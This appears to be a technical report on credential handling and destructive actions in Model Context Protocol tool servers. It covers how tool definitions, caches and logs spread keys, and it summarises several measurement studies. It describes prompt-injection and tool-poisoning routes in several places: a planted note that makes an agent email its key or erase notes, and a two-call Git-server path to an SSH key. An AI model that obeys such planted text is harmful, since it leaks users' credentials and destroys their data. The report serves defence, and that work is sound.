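# Security risks of tool servers for LLM agents: credential handling and destructive actions

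## How an agent finds and calls a tool on a server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets applications built on large language models (LLMs) find and use tools offered by other programs. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it carries out some of that text as actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or deleting a file. A program that offers such actions is a tool server, and MCP has become the usual way to connect one to a model. Connecting one carries two risks. The server's password or key may end up in a log file or be exposed to the model or a stranger, and a tool may delete, reset or overwrite data before a person has approved it.

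Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP as open source in November 2024. On 9 December 2025 it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The fund is part of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic promised not to change the project's governance, so its maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol. ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code all support MCP. The maintainers published the current specification on 28 July 2026, and the main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

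The project also runs an official registry, a public catalogue in which anyone can list a server. It opened in preview in September 2025. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the full registry in August 2026 and counted 21,643 servers with 72,606 published versions. This count is a rough guide to the number of servers in use. It includes 2,548 entries that pointed to source code that was no longer there. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry covers only publicly accessible servers, which leaves out those that companies run for their own staff. An entry gives a description and either a package to install or an address to connect to, but it does not list the server's tools. Finding out what they are requires reading the source code or connecting to the server and requesting a list.

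### The path of one call

The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. It runs the model and decides which servers to connect to. For each server, the host creates one client, a component that exchanges messages with that server. Because clients are part of the host, this section refers only to the host and the server.

The host first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts, their types and, optionally, default values and examples. It may also include annotations, which are labels that describe the tool's behaviour but don't enforce it. The sample server in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* has a tool named `weather_current`, which requires a `location` argument and accepts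 an optional `units` argument with three allowed values and a default of `metric`.

Next the host merges the definitions from all its servers and places them in the model's context, the text the model receives as input. (A host with many servers may hold definitions back until the model needs them.) Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. The merging matters for security because the model receives every server's definitions together, so one server's text is still in context when the model generates a call to another server's tool. The definitions can add a lot of text. Kraishan's scanner recovered 69,027 tool declarations from 4,238 code repositories, an average of about sixteen per repository.

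Suppose the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model picks `weather_current` and writes out the arguments: the city, and `imperial` in place of the default, which is listed in the schema the model received as text. The maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model may decide from context to call one, without a command from the user. They also recommend that hosts always let a person refuse a call, but a host can ignore this and still conform to the specification.

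The host forwards the model's choice to the server as a `tools/call` request, which contains the tool's name and arguments. Since the July 2026 revision, the protocol has kept no session, so a server cannot rely on an earlier handshake to identify the caller.

The server's own code then looks up the weather in a database or through an outside service, sending a key if the service requires one. The model plays no part in this step, and the request that triggered it needs to contain only a city and a unit. The outside service receives a valid key and a well-formed query, but it ordinarily cannot tell whether the query originated with the user, the model or a sentence on a web page that the model read.

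Finally, the server returns a result, here a line of text giving 68°F and light winds. The host adds it to the context, and the model answers the user or makes another call. The host usually handles failures the same way. The maintainers recommend that hosts show the model a tool's error messages so that it can correct a mistake, such as a badly formed date, and try again. Anything a server's author puts into an error message is therefore likely to reach the model too. A server may also reply that it needs something from the user before it can finish, which MCP calls elicitation.

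### Local and remote servers

A local server is a program on the user's own machine. The host launches it and exchanges lines of text with it over standard input and standard output, the channels that operating systems give every program. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies the format. In the Model Context Protocol tutorial for Claude Desktop, the user sets up a file-management server by adding a few lines to a configuration file, including a command that fetches and starts the server and a list of the folders it may touch. The server runs with the permissions of the user's account, so the operating system lets it do anything to any file that the user could do, and only the server's own code keeps it to the listed folders. Anyone who installs a local server from the registry is likewise running a stranger's code with access to their files, network connection and credentials.

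A remote server runs elsewhere, typically on the machines of the company whose service it gives access to. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, runs one on its own platform. The host sends each message to a single web address as an HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when it submits a form. The user does not have to run any of the server's code, which removes the danger described in the previous paragraph but introduces another. A remote server usually has many callers, and it has to establish on every request who is asking and what they may do. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends access tokens for this, which are usually short-lived credentials issued through a standard called OAuth; local servers should instead take their credentials from the environment in which they start. Authorization is optional, however, so a remote server that answers anyone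 who finds its address is still a valid MCP server.

"Local" and "remote" describe where a server runs, which is a poor guide to where its actions take effect. A local server may hold the key to a company's production database in another country. Some local servers also use HTTP, and without precautions a malicious website can reach them through the user's browser. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires HTTP servers to check which site a request comes from, and recommends that local ones accept connections only from the machine they run on.

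### Credentials, environment variables and prompt injection

A credential is any value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password or an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API key is a long string that the service issues so that programs can identify themselves when they send those requests. A typical API key works for anyone who presents it until someone revokes it.

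A server that has to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, can give the model an identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3` and accept it back as an argument later. Unless the server checks who is calling, anyone who has the identifier can use the basket, so the identifier is a credential stored in the model's context. For servers without that check, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* advises using identifiers that cannot be guessed and that expire.

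An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. For instance, a host that launches a local server can set one called `NOTES_API_KEY`, and the server's code can look up the value by that name. The value isn't sent in any MCP message, so it reaches the model only if some software copies it into the model's input.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in content that the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. This is possible because the user's request and a sentence buried in an email both reach the model as text in its context, and the model has to infer which to obey. Tool results are an obvious route for these attacks, since they often contain text that outsiders wrote. Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's own description, which security researchers call tool poisoning. The tool poisoning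 patterns that Kraishan searched for include orders to hide actions from the user and to read credential files before doing anything else.

### A flawed notes server

Consider a small server for keeping notes, invented for illustration. It has three tools. `search_notes` finds notes that contain a given text, `delete_note` removes one note for good, and `reset_workspace` removes all of them. Its author has defined `delete_note` as follows:

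```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Deletes a note.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "note_id": { "type": "string" },
      "api_key": { "type": "string", "default": "FAKE-KEY-12345" }
    },
    "required": ["note_id"],
    "examples": [
      { "note_id": "n-17", "api_key": "FAKE-KEY-12345" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The other two definitions follow the same pattern. `search_notes` takes a `query` instead of a `note_id`. `reset_workspace` takes only the key, and its description is "Resets the workspace." The key value shown is fake and stands in for a working key to the notes service.

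The server includes the key in its answer to `tools/list`, so every host that connects receives it and will normally show it to the model before anyone has called a tool. The key appears twice in each definition, so a developer who deleted the default would still leave the copy in the example. The key argument is also optional. A `default` in a schema does nothing by itself, but the server's code presumably uses it when a call arrives without a key. If so, a caller without a key acts with the author's.

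The remaining faults would exist even if nobody ever copied the key. One key serves all three tools, so a user who connects the server only to search their notes also gives the model the ability to erase them. None of the definitions has annotations, so a host has only names and descriptions to tell it that a reset needs more care than a search. The description "Resets the workspace" is ambiguous, since it could also mean restoring a window layout. `reset_workspace` has no parameter for choosing a workspace, and the model can erase the whole collection with a call that is arguably simpler than a search, which requires a query.

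Who can read a credential is independent of what the credential permits. A stranger who copies a search-only key can read every note but delete none. If the key permits deletion, the model can empty the workspace by calling `reset_workspace`, even if no model, log or stranger has ever seen the key. An attacker may trigger that call by planting the right sentence in a note, without ever learning the key.

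## Secrets in text that the model reads

Model-visible text is all the text that a host puts into the model's context in normal operation. It includes the user's messages, the tool definitions the host has loaded, the results and error messages that servers return, and the model's own earlier output, which the host feeds back on the next turn. It does not include an environment variable that the server's code reads but never copies into a reply. A secret in model-visible text is a credential that appears there and gives some of its possible readers access they would not otherwise have.

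A model can repeat any secret in its context, and a prompt injection attack can instruct it to. A secret is at risk even if the model never repeats it, because hosts store and forward the context to give users a conversation history and help developers find faults. The systems that hold these copies rarely protect them as they would passwords.

### Where a credential enters

The `api_key` default in the notes server is the plainest case. A key in an example value is just as visible, and *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, lists this problem as "Example Value Leakage". A key in an `enum`, which lists the only values an argument may take, is worse because a model that follows the schema has to write the key into its call. Since July 2026, schemas may use any keyword of JSON Schema, the standard they are written in (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so anyone checking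 a schema for secrets has to read all of it.

Python servers can publish a key by accident. The official Python development kit builds each input schema from the signature of the tool's function, including default values. Suppose the notes author tries to keep the key out of the source code by writing `api_key: str = os.environ["NOTES_API_KEY"]` in the signature. Python evaluates a default once, when it defines the function, so the published schema contains the key itself. A search of the source code would find only the variable's name.

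A description can contain a key too, usually because the author wanted to explain how to call the tool ("pass this token to authenticate").

Some servers require the model to supply a key as a tool argument, so the user pastes the key into the chat and the model copies it into the call. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports this pattern in Superargs, a wrapper that uses the chat to collect settings a server would normally receive at start-up. A community-built server for the design program Figma also let users set their access token through a tool call, then saved the token to a file that every account on the machine could read.

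The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets a schema mark an argument with `x-mcp-header`. The host then copies the argument's value into an HTTP header so that network equipment can route the request. The protocol advises against marking passwords, keys or tokens, because that equipment can read the headers.

Tool results can expose credentials when a server returns more than the task needs. A file-reading tool will return a `.env` file, where developers commonly keep keys, like any other file.

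Error messages mostly reach the model by the same route. The error from a failed request to an outside service is a likely place for a key to appear, because many programs include the request's address or headers in the message, and some services accept the key as part of the address. Evidence of harm is thin, though. In *Credential leak via error messages*, the security vendor PolicyLayer reports that, as of April 2026, it had found no named and reproduced incident in which a tool returned a live key in an error and the agent then leaked it into a public transcript.

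In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) probed 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and flagged 18 for exposing tokens, credentials or internal configuration in error messages, logs or responses. Padilla had not measured the accuracy of the individual tests, so some of the 18 may be false alarms.

Debug output is text that a program prints to show its developer what it is doing. The model can read this text if the host captures it and adds it to the context, as hosts commonly do with scripts that an agent runs.

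### How one key in a schema becomes many copies

Suppose the notes server runs remotely, with its key still in the schema. The server first exposes the key in its response to `tools/list`, which anyone on the internet can get if the server doesn't authenticate callers. In Padilla's scan of 21 July 2026, 106 of 464 confirmed servers let callers use their tools without a credential.

The next copy may sit in a cache, a temporary store that saves a program from asking for the same thing twice. Since July 2026, a server has to label each tool list with a lifetime and a scope, `public` or `private`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), any host or shared gateway may store a `public` list and serve it to any user, even if the list came from a call that required authentication. The guidance describes `public` as appropriate for lists that are identical for all users. The notes server's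 list, including the key, is identical for all users, so an author who follows the guidance and marks it `public` lets a company's gateway give the key to employees who have no access to the server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit marks lists `private` with a lifetime of zero by default, so an author who uses it has to choose `public` deliberately.

The host then sends the key to the model with the rest of the definition. Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the key goes to the company that runs the model, typically again with each new message.

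When the model calls `delete_note`, it may write the default key into the call even though the argument is optional. The key is then in the conversation as well as the tool definition, and the host may display it in a confirmation prompt and save it in the transcript. Trail of Bits found in 2025 that the coding applications Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs in files that any account on the machine could read.

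Other systems the developer has connected may make further copies of the key. Monitoring software may record the call. A memory feature, which saves notes from one conversation for use in later ones, may store the key and bring it back weeks afterwards. If the user asks for a script to tidy up old notes, the model may write the key into it, and the user may then publish the script.

Deleting the key from the schema does not remove any of these copies. A host may keep using a cached list until it expires, or longer if the server is unreachable. The author has to revoke the key to make the copies harmless.

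### The five-stage chain

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a misplaced key to damage in five stages. The right-hand column applies them to the notes server.

| Stage | General description | Notes server |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone puts a reusable secret into a message, prompt template, source file, tool definition or server configuration | The author writes the key as a default |
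| Propagation | Context, history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages duplicate it | The model copies the key into a call, and the host logs the call |
| Trigger | Prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse | A planted note asks the model to include its settings in an email |
| Execution | A broadly privileged token permits reading, writing, deletion or spending | The recipient deletes every note |
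| Persistence | The token goes on working outside the original agent, user and session | The key works from any computer until the author revokes it |

Kenney and colleagues argue that developers can rule out the introduction and propagation stages by keeping reusable credentials out of any text the model sees. The later stages need other defences, because an agent can still call `reset_workspace` without seeing the key. The team works for a company that sells a vault, which stores the key and adds it to requests outside the model's view, but their argument implies that a vault alone is not enough.

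The stages don't always occur in order, and an attacker can skip some of them. Someone who reads the key in a public tool list needs no trigger, because the model plays no part in the theft. Persistence is better understood as a property of the key than as a later stage, because a static key can be replayed from the day the service issues it. This is why the number of copies matters so much.

### Hard cases

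A placeholder such as `your-api-key-here` in a tool's schema is not a real credential, so it leaks nothing. The key argument is still a flaw, because it prompts the model to find a key. The model may ask the user for one or use a different key from its context.

Most sample keys in vendor documentation are inert strings, but some work. NASA's open-data service, for example, accepts `DEMO_KEY` from anyone, at a low rate limit. `DEMO_KEY` is a credential in the ordinary sense because it grants access, but that access is already open to everyone. The definition above therefore covers only text that gives a reader access they would not otherwise have, which excludes `DEMO_KEY` in an example. Kraishan's scanner also skips documented sample keys.

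Vendors expect developers to put publishable keys in web pages, where any visitor can read them. Payment companies issue these keys so that a shop's page can submit card details, and issue a separate secret key for refunds and account data. A publishable key in a schema is therefore not a secret. Whether a key is safe to expose depends on what it permits, which can change, so a developer has to check the vendor's current documentation before treating any key as public.

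A key shared by all users is still a secret, because it gives outsiders the author's access to the notes service. It is also awkward to revoke, because doing so cuts off every user at once. Its secrecy is easy to overlook because the author obtains one key and every installation uses it, so it can seem to belong to nobody. The caching rules encourage the same mistake, because they depend on whether a list contains user-specific data, and a shared key is not specific to any user.

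State handles are the hardest case. These identifiers, such as the shopping basket's `bsk_a1b2c3`, replaced the protocol's sessions in July 2026. On a server that doesn't authenticate its callers, a handle works as a credential, so it needs to stay secret. But the server's author can't remove it from the text the model reads, because the model has to copy it from one call to the next.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read or insert a handle, the string that identifies a user's basket, can exploit it. An attacker who reads the handle can access the user's basket. An attacker can also plant a sentence containing their own handle, so that the user's agent stores private data where the attacker can collect it. Kale blames the new specification, but this is fair only for servers that don't check their callers. If a server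 authenticates each request and confirms that the caller owns the basket, a stolen handle doesn't give access. The Agentic AI Foundation tells developers to define expiry, ownership checks and cleanup for handles. On a server without authentication, a random handle prevents guessing, but anyone who reads the transcript can use the handle until it expires.

### Leaks in agent skills

The most detailed measurement of leaked credentials is for agent skills, which are similar to tool servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions and, usually, scripts. The host loads the instructions into the model's context and the agent runs the scripts, generally on the user's machine. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that were on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026.

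A search for credential-related words and key formats narrowed the sample to 8,679 skills. The team then searched the instructions for sentences that combined a credential with an action such as sending or storing, and for phrases typical of prompt injection or social engineering. They also searched the code for credentials that a script passed to a network, logging or file-writing function. This left 3,156 skills to run.

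Each of these skills ran in an isolated container with an agent and a set of fake keys. Every skill's keys contained a unique marker, so the team could trace any marker found in network traffic, an undeclared file or printed output back to that skill. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with an attack planted in content the skill would read, such as a web page containing an instruction for the agent to output the API key. A skill stayed in the study if it leaked in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attacked run. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 remaining skills and cleared 907, mostly because the skill openly declared that it sent the credential and needed to do so.

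The other 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 security issues. The reviewers judged 83 of these skills malicious and 437 careless. The true share may be higher, because the team never ran skills without keyword matches and its code analysis could not follow a key once a script had copied it to another variable.

Printed output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, the 73.5% that Chen and colleagues attribute to debug logging. (It accounted for 59% of all 1,708 issues.) Developers had printed tokens while testing and left those lines in the published skills. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens. Because the host adds a script's printed output to the context, a user or attacker could get the tokens by asking the model for them. Most of the rest were hardcoded credentials,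 with 249 issues in 107 skills. Removing these did not fully fix the problem, because the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

The 73.5% figure does not apply to tool servers, because a server's printed output usually does not reach the model. A local MCP server uses standard output for the protocol's own messages, and the maintainers say logs should go to standard error or monitoring software. Nothing in the protocol adds those logs to the model's context. A line of code that would leak a token from a skill to the model will therefore usually leak it from a server into a log, where other people and programs can still read it, including an agent with access to the user's files. Hardcoded keys are a risk in servers too, since anyone who downloads the package can read them. So is including too much in output, which on a server causes harm through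 results and error messages.

### Leaks in MCP servers

In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 10,655 MCP servers from GitHub and several public registries. Their program reads source code without running it and looks for paths from a source, where sensitive data enters, to a sink, where someone might observe it. Sources include hardcoded keys, files such as `.env`, and variables with names like `password`. The sinks are log or print statements, requests to outside services, and values that a tool returns.

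The analysis converts each server's code, written in any of five programming languages, into a database it can query. Six rules then pick out candidate sources and sinks. A filter discards harmless lookalikes, such as `tokens_used`, which counts the units of text a model has processed. Finally, the analysis checks whether data can get from source to sink through assignments, function calls or the fields of an object.

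The program flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%. Yan and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and confirmed 192, a precision of 96%. They also report no false negatives, but they sampled only flagged servers, so the check can't show how many leaks the program missed.

Of the 1,317 servers, 1,110 matched the rule for passwords, keys and tokens in logs, 628 matched the rule for personal data in logs, such as email addresses, and 293 had hardcoded secrets. (A server can match several rules.) At most 53 matched the two rules that follow sensitive data to an outside request (43 servers) or a tool result (10 servers), although the paper's title suggests secrets escaping to the model.

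Even those 53 include servers that did nothing wrong. In one of the paper's case studies, a server reads its Brave search key from an environment variable and sends it to Brave in a request header. Any server that uses an API key has to send it to the service that issued it in order to log in, but Yan and colleagues count this as a leak because the key leaves the machine and the remote service might log or misuse it. The study is good evidence that many servers write credentials to logs. It shows very few cases in which a server passes one to the model, although static analysis may miss some, particularly in error messages that the code builds as it runs.

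### Secrets in schemas remain uncounted

None of these studies specifically measures credentials in schemas or examples. Yan and colleagues have no rule for schemas. Chen and colleagues excluded comments, documentation and example blocks with placeholder text from their code analysis, which was a sensible way to avoid false alarms but may also have hidden some real keys. Kraishan's census looked for insecure handling of secrets in source code and puts it at 0.26% of scanned servers after correcting for false alarms. It searched the tool definitions it recovered for hidden instructions, not credentials.

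How often tool schemas contain working keys is unknown. The closest evidence concerns how much servers put in their schemas. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that, across 1,856 MCP tools, optional schema fields are much less common than required ones. If defaults and examples are equally rare, few schemas have an obvious place for a key, but this is a guess. A study could measure the frequency by connecting to live servers, requesting their tool lists and searching the responses for working keys. Searching only the source code would miss keys that Python copies in from the environment.

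### Repairing the notes server

The repaired definition of `delete_note` has no argument for a key:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Deletes a note.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "note_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["note_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The server now supplies the key itself. In outline, its code reads:

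```python
KEY = os.environ["NOTES_API_KEY"]

def delete_note(note_id):
    try:
        notes_service.delete(note_id, key=KEY)
    except Exception:
        raise ToolError("The notes service could not delete that note.") from None
    return "Note deleted."
```

The model chooses a note, and the server adds the credential after the call arrives. Adobe's *Protecting secrets* (2026) recommends this arrangement to developers who build MCP servers with its software. It advises them to keep secrets out of tool definitions and any arguments the model can see, to authenticate on the server, and to remove credentials from anything they write to a log. The fixed error message matters as much as the shorter schema, because without it a failed request could produce an error that quotes the key, and the host would pass that error to the model.

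Hosts that have cached the old definition may keep sending `api_key` for a while. The line `"additionalProperties": false` makes such a call invalid, so the server can refuse it, preferably with a message that doesn't repeat the value. The author also has to remove the argument from `search_notes` and `reset_workspace`, issue a new key and revoke the old one.

The repair protects only the key: the server will still delete notes for anyone whose call it accepts.

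## Where a server's credentials are stored and how they reach it

The repaired notes server reads its key from an environment variable, which keeps the key out of the model's context. For a local server, the host normally sets that variable by copying the value from a configuration file on the user's disk, so anyone who can open that file can read the key.

The MCP specification doesn't cover how a server logs in to the services behind it (Stack Overflow, *Is that allowed?*, 2026), so each server's author decides where to store the credentials and how the server gets them. Five arrangements are common.

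| Arrangement | Who can read the credential | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the source code | Anyone with a copy of the code, including old versions | Publish a new release and get every user to install it |
| Written in the host's configuration file | Programs running under the user's account, other accounts if the file's permissions allow, and anyone who gets a backup or published copy | Edit the file on every machine |
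| Passed as an environment variable | The server, the programs it starts, and anyone who can read the place the value came from | Change the value at its origin and restart the server |
| Obtained through an OAuth sign-in | The program that holds the token and the server that receives it | The token expires, and the program requests another |
| Added to the request by a vault or broker | The vault or broker, its administrators and the service that receives the request | Change it once, in the vault |

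### Keys in source code

*MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) identifies two servers whose published code contained a working key. The Excel Master MCP Server included a key for Gemini, Google's language model, and dify-for-dsl had a hard-coded `API_KEY`. Anyone who downloads such a server can run up charges on its developer's account, and an automated script could bring the bill to hundreds or thousands of dollars.

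### Configuration files and environment variables

A host such as Claude Desktop keeps a list of the local servers it should start. The entry for the notes server might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["notes_server.py"],
      "env": { "NOTES_API_KEY": "FAKE-KEY-12345" }
    }
  }
}
```

The key is stored in the file, and the host passes it to the server as an environment variable, so two of the five arrangements apply at once. Passing the variable is only the last step, and the value might equally have come from a `.env` file or a vault. This explains why two pieces of advice seem to conflict. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say local servers should take credentials from the environment, while *MCP-38* recommends a dedicated secret manager over environment variables and configuration files. A launcher that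 fetches the key from a vault and sets the variable when the server starts follows the maintainers' advice and most of *MCP-38*'s.

In April 2025, Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS stored keys in plain text and was readable by every account on the machine. Malware that runs as the user can search the usual locations for such files, and backup software may copy them to cloud storage. Trail of Bits recommends the credential stores built into operating systems, such as the macOS Keychain, which encrypt their contents.

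Write access can be as harmful as read access. Under some system settings, other accounts could also change the file where the Figma server kept the user's token. An attacker could replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and the user would then save confidential designs to that account.

Another tool server can also expose the file, because local servers run with the user's permissions. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for tools that return files they should not read, and found one in Anthropic's own Git server. Its `git_add` tool, which marks files for the next commit, did not check that a file belonged to the repository. A prompt injection attack could therefore make the model call `git_add` with a path to the user's SSH key, which logs the user in to other machines, and then call `git_diff_staged`, which shows what has been marked.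 The second call would return the key's contents as a tool result, and the host would add them to the model's context. The same two calls could have fetched the configuration file that holds the notes key. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

Huang and colleagues planted fake credentials outside the area each tool needed, then ran the malicious call with and without an operating-system sandbox. They also ran a harmless call inside the sandbox to check that the tool still worked. They confirmed 150 cases, and the sandbox stopped all of them. In 136 cases, the unprotected tool returned the planted text in its response, which served as proof. They chose promising candidates from a catalogue of 21,097 servers and assumed that the agent would make the malicious call, so 150 is not an estimate of how many servers have the problem.

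Other programs on the machine may still be able to read a key that is kept out of the file. On Linux, a program can normally read the environment variables of other programs running under the same account. *MCP-38* describes a tool called `printEnv` that returns every variable, including cloud and database passwords. An agent that can run shell commands can read environment variables without such a tool.

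### Published configuration files

People also publish these files, often by committing them to a public repository along with their code. In March 2026 GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reported 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files. Stocks's *29 Million Secrets Leaked on GitHub Last Year* reports that GitGuardian confirmed 2,117 of them were valid. Google API keys were the most common type of valid secret, at 19.2%, followed by connection strings for PostgreSQL databases at 14%, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). A connection string usually contains the database's address, user name and password. These counts don't show how often people who set up a server publish its key.

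Instructions for MCP servers often recommend putting credentials directly in configuration files, according to a GitGuardian finding reported by SecurityBrief US. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that some server owners had put their own GitHub tokens in the sample configurations they published for others to copy. Anyone who took such a token could alter the server and add malicious instructions to its tool descriptions.

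### OAuth sign-ins

In an OAuth sign-in, the host opens the user's browser at an authorization server, which issues tokens. The user logs in and approves the request. The browser returns a one-time code to the host, which exchanges it for an access token and sometimes a refresh token. The host must also present a secret that it generated at the start, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. The user's password never reaches the host or the tool server. The host sends the access token to the tool server in a request header that the model does not see.

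This sign-in gives the host access to the tool server. A server that reads the user's files on another service needs a separate token for that service, which it should obtain through its own sign-in and store itself. Both the host and the server therefore hold tokens, and anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

OAuth is also easy to get wrong. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers it tested, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked data or a stolen account. The study began with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and excluded those it could not test automatically or safely. All 119 that remained let unknown applications register themselves, and 96.6% had flaws in that step, so servers that register applications by hand may do better.

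### Vaults and brokers

A vault stores credentials and releases them to approved programs. A broker instead adds the credential to each request, so the program making the request never holds it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, puts a broker in a separate container beside the agent's. The agent sends a request to a local address without including a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. The broker also restricts where requests can go, how many the agent can send and how large they can be. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but cannot copy the key.

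The security company Astrix offers a weaker arrangement. Its MCP Secret Wrapper fetches a secret from a vault when the server starts and places it in the server's environment variables. This removes the plain-text file, from which backups and careless commits would have picked up the secret. The secret is still in the running server's environment, however, so Skverer (2025), writing for Astrix in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, goes too far in saying that the wrapper leaves no exposed secrets on the machine.

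### How a server may ask the user for a secret

A server can ask the user for something during a call through elicitation, which has two modes. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets different rules for each.

In form mode, the server sends a list of fields, and the host shows them as a form and returns the user's answers. Servers must not use forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, but they may ask for a name or email address.

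Servers must use URL mode to request secrets. The server sends a web address, and the host shows it in full and asks the user whether to open it. If the user agrees, the host opens the page so that neither it nor the model can see what the user types. The user enters the key on the server's own page, and the server stores it under that user's identity for later calls.

The rules differ because a form's answers pass through the host, which may log them or add them to the conversation. Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed URL mode in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, arguing that credentials must never pass through intermediary systems. They also considered letting the host sign in to the outside service and hand the token to the server. They rejected this because it would be token passthrough, in which a server forwards a token issued to someone else, and MCP forbids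 that.

The host is told only that the user agreed to open the page. The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the notice sent to the host when the user had finished, so the host now repeats the original call and the server checks whether it has what it needs.

URL mode makes a new kind of phishing possible. An attacker with an account on an honest server starts a request that needs access to a cloud drive, for example. The server produces a link, and the attacker sends it to another user of the same server. The victim recognises the server and approves access to their own drive, but the server stores the resulting token under the attacker's account. To prevent this, a server must check that the person who opens the link is the person who started the request, usually with a login cookie.

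These rules don't stop a malicious server from showing a form that asks for a password or linking to a fake bank website. The host must show which server sent the request and which site the link would open, but the user still has to notice that something is wrong. Hosts may also support only forms. A server connected to such a host has no permitted way to request a key through MCP, so the user will probably put the key in the configuration file.

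### Rotation and short lifetimes

Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and revoking the old one. Owners often don't do this, even after a credential leaks. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% a year later. It says teams fear breaking running systems when they change a key. The secrets came from public code in general, so the rate may be different for tool server keys, though nothing about MCP makes a static key easier to replace.

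Short-lived access tokens expire without anyone having to remember to revoke them. A token that lasts an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends such tokens. For applications that can't keep a permanent secret, including desktop hosts, it also requires authorization servers to issue a new refresh token each time the application uses one. A short lifetime does little against an attacker with ongoing access to the token store, who can read each new token as well.

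### Static keys and keys in code

Skverer's survey, published by Astrix, is the usual source for how servers handle credentials. Astrix sells software that manages credentials for programs and agents, and it released the Secret Wrapper on the same day as the results. The survey collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to read each one's README file, the page that introduces a project. It reported that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static ones such as API keys, and 8.5% use OAuth. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials that the model could not classify. Environment variables supplied 79% of the API keys.

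About 30% of the repositories were not servers, so the percentages are probably based on fewer than 4,000 real ones. Skverer also acknowledges that the model probably misjudged some of the 88%. The broad finding that static keys far outnumber OAuth is more reliable, because it would hold even if the model had made many such errors.

Studies of source code give far smaller numbers because they ask something else.

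| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Credentials that public README files mention | 53% static, 8.5% OAuth |
| Yan and colleagues | Hardcoded secrets in 10,655 servers' code | 2.7% flagged |
| Kraishan | Insecure secret handling in 14,353 servers' code | 0.69% flagged, 0.26% after correction |
| Zhou and colleagues | How 7,973 live remote servers check their callers | 40.6% no check, 30.5% OAuth, 29% static token or key |
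| Padilla | OAuth on 414 internet-facing servers | 8.2% use it |

The repaired notes server would be among the 53% that Skverer's survey counts as static, since its README would tell users to obtain an API key and set `NOTES_API_KEY`. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Kraishan would flag it, because its code contains no key. The original server, with its key in the schema, would also count as static in Skverer's survey, and a search of the code should find it too. The 53% is therefore not the share of servers that leak keys, and Kraishan's 0.26% doesn't show that static keys are rare. A static key kept in a private, well-protected place is a lesser problem than a published one.

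Zhou et al. and Padilla measured how remote servers identify their callers. A server can require every caller to sign in with OAuth and still use one static key for the service behind it, so the OAuth figures from these two studies should not be compared with Skverer's 8.5%. The two studies' figures also differ from each other, presumably because their samples differ.

### An agent that never sees the secret

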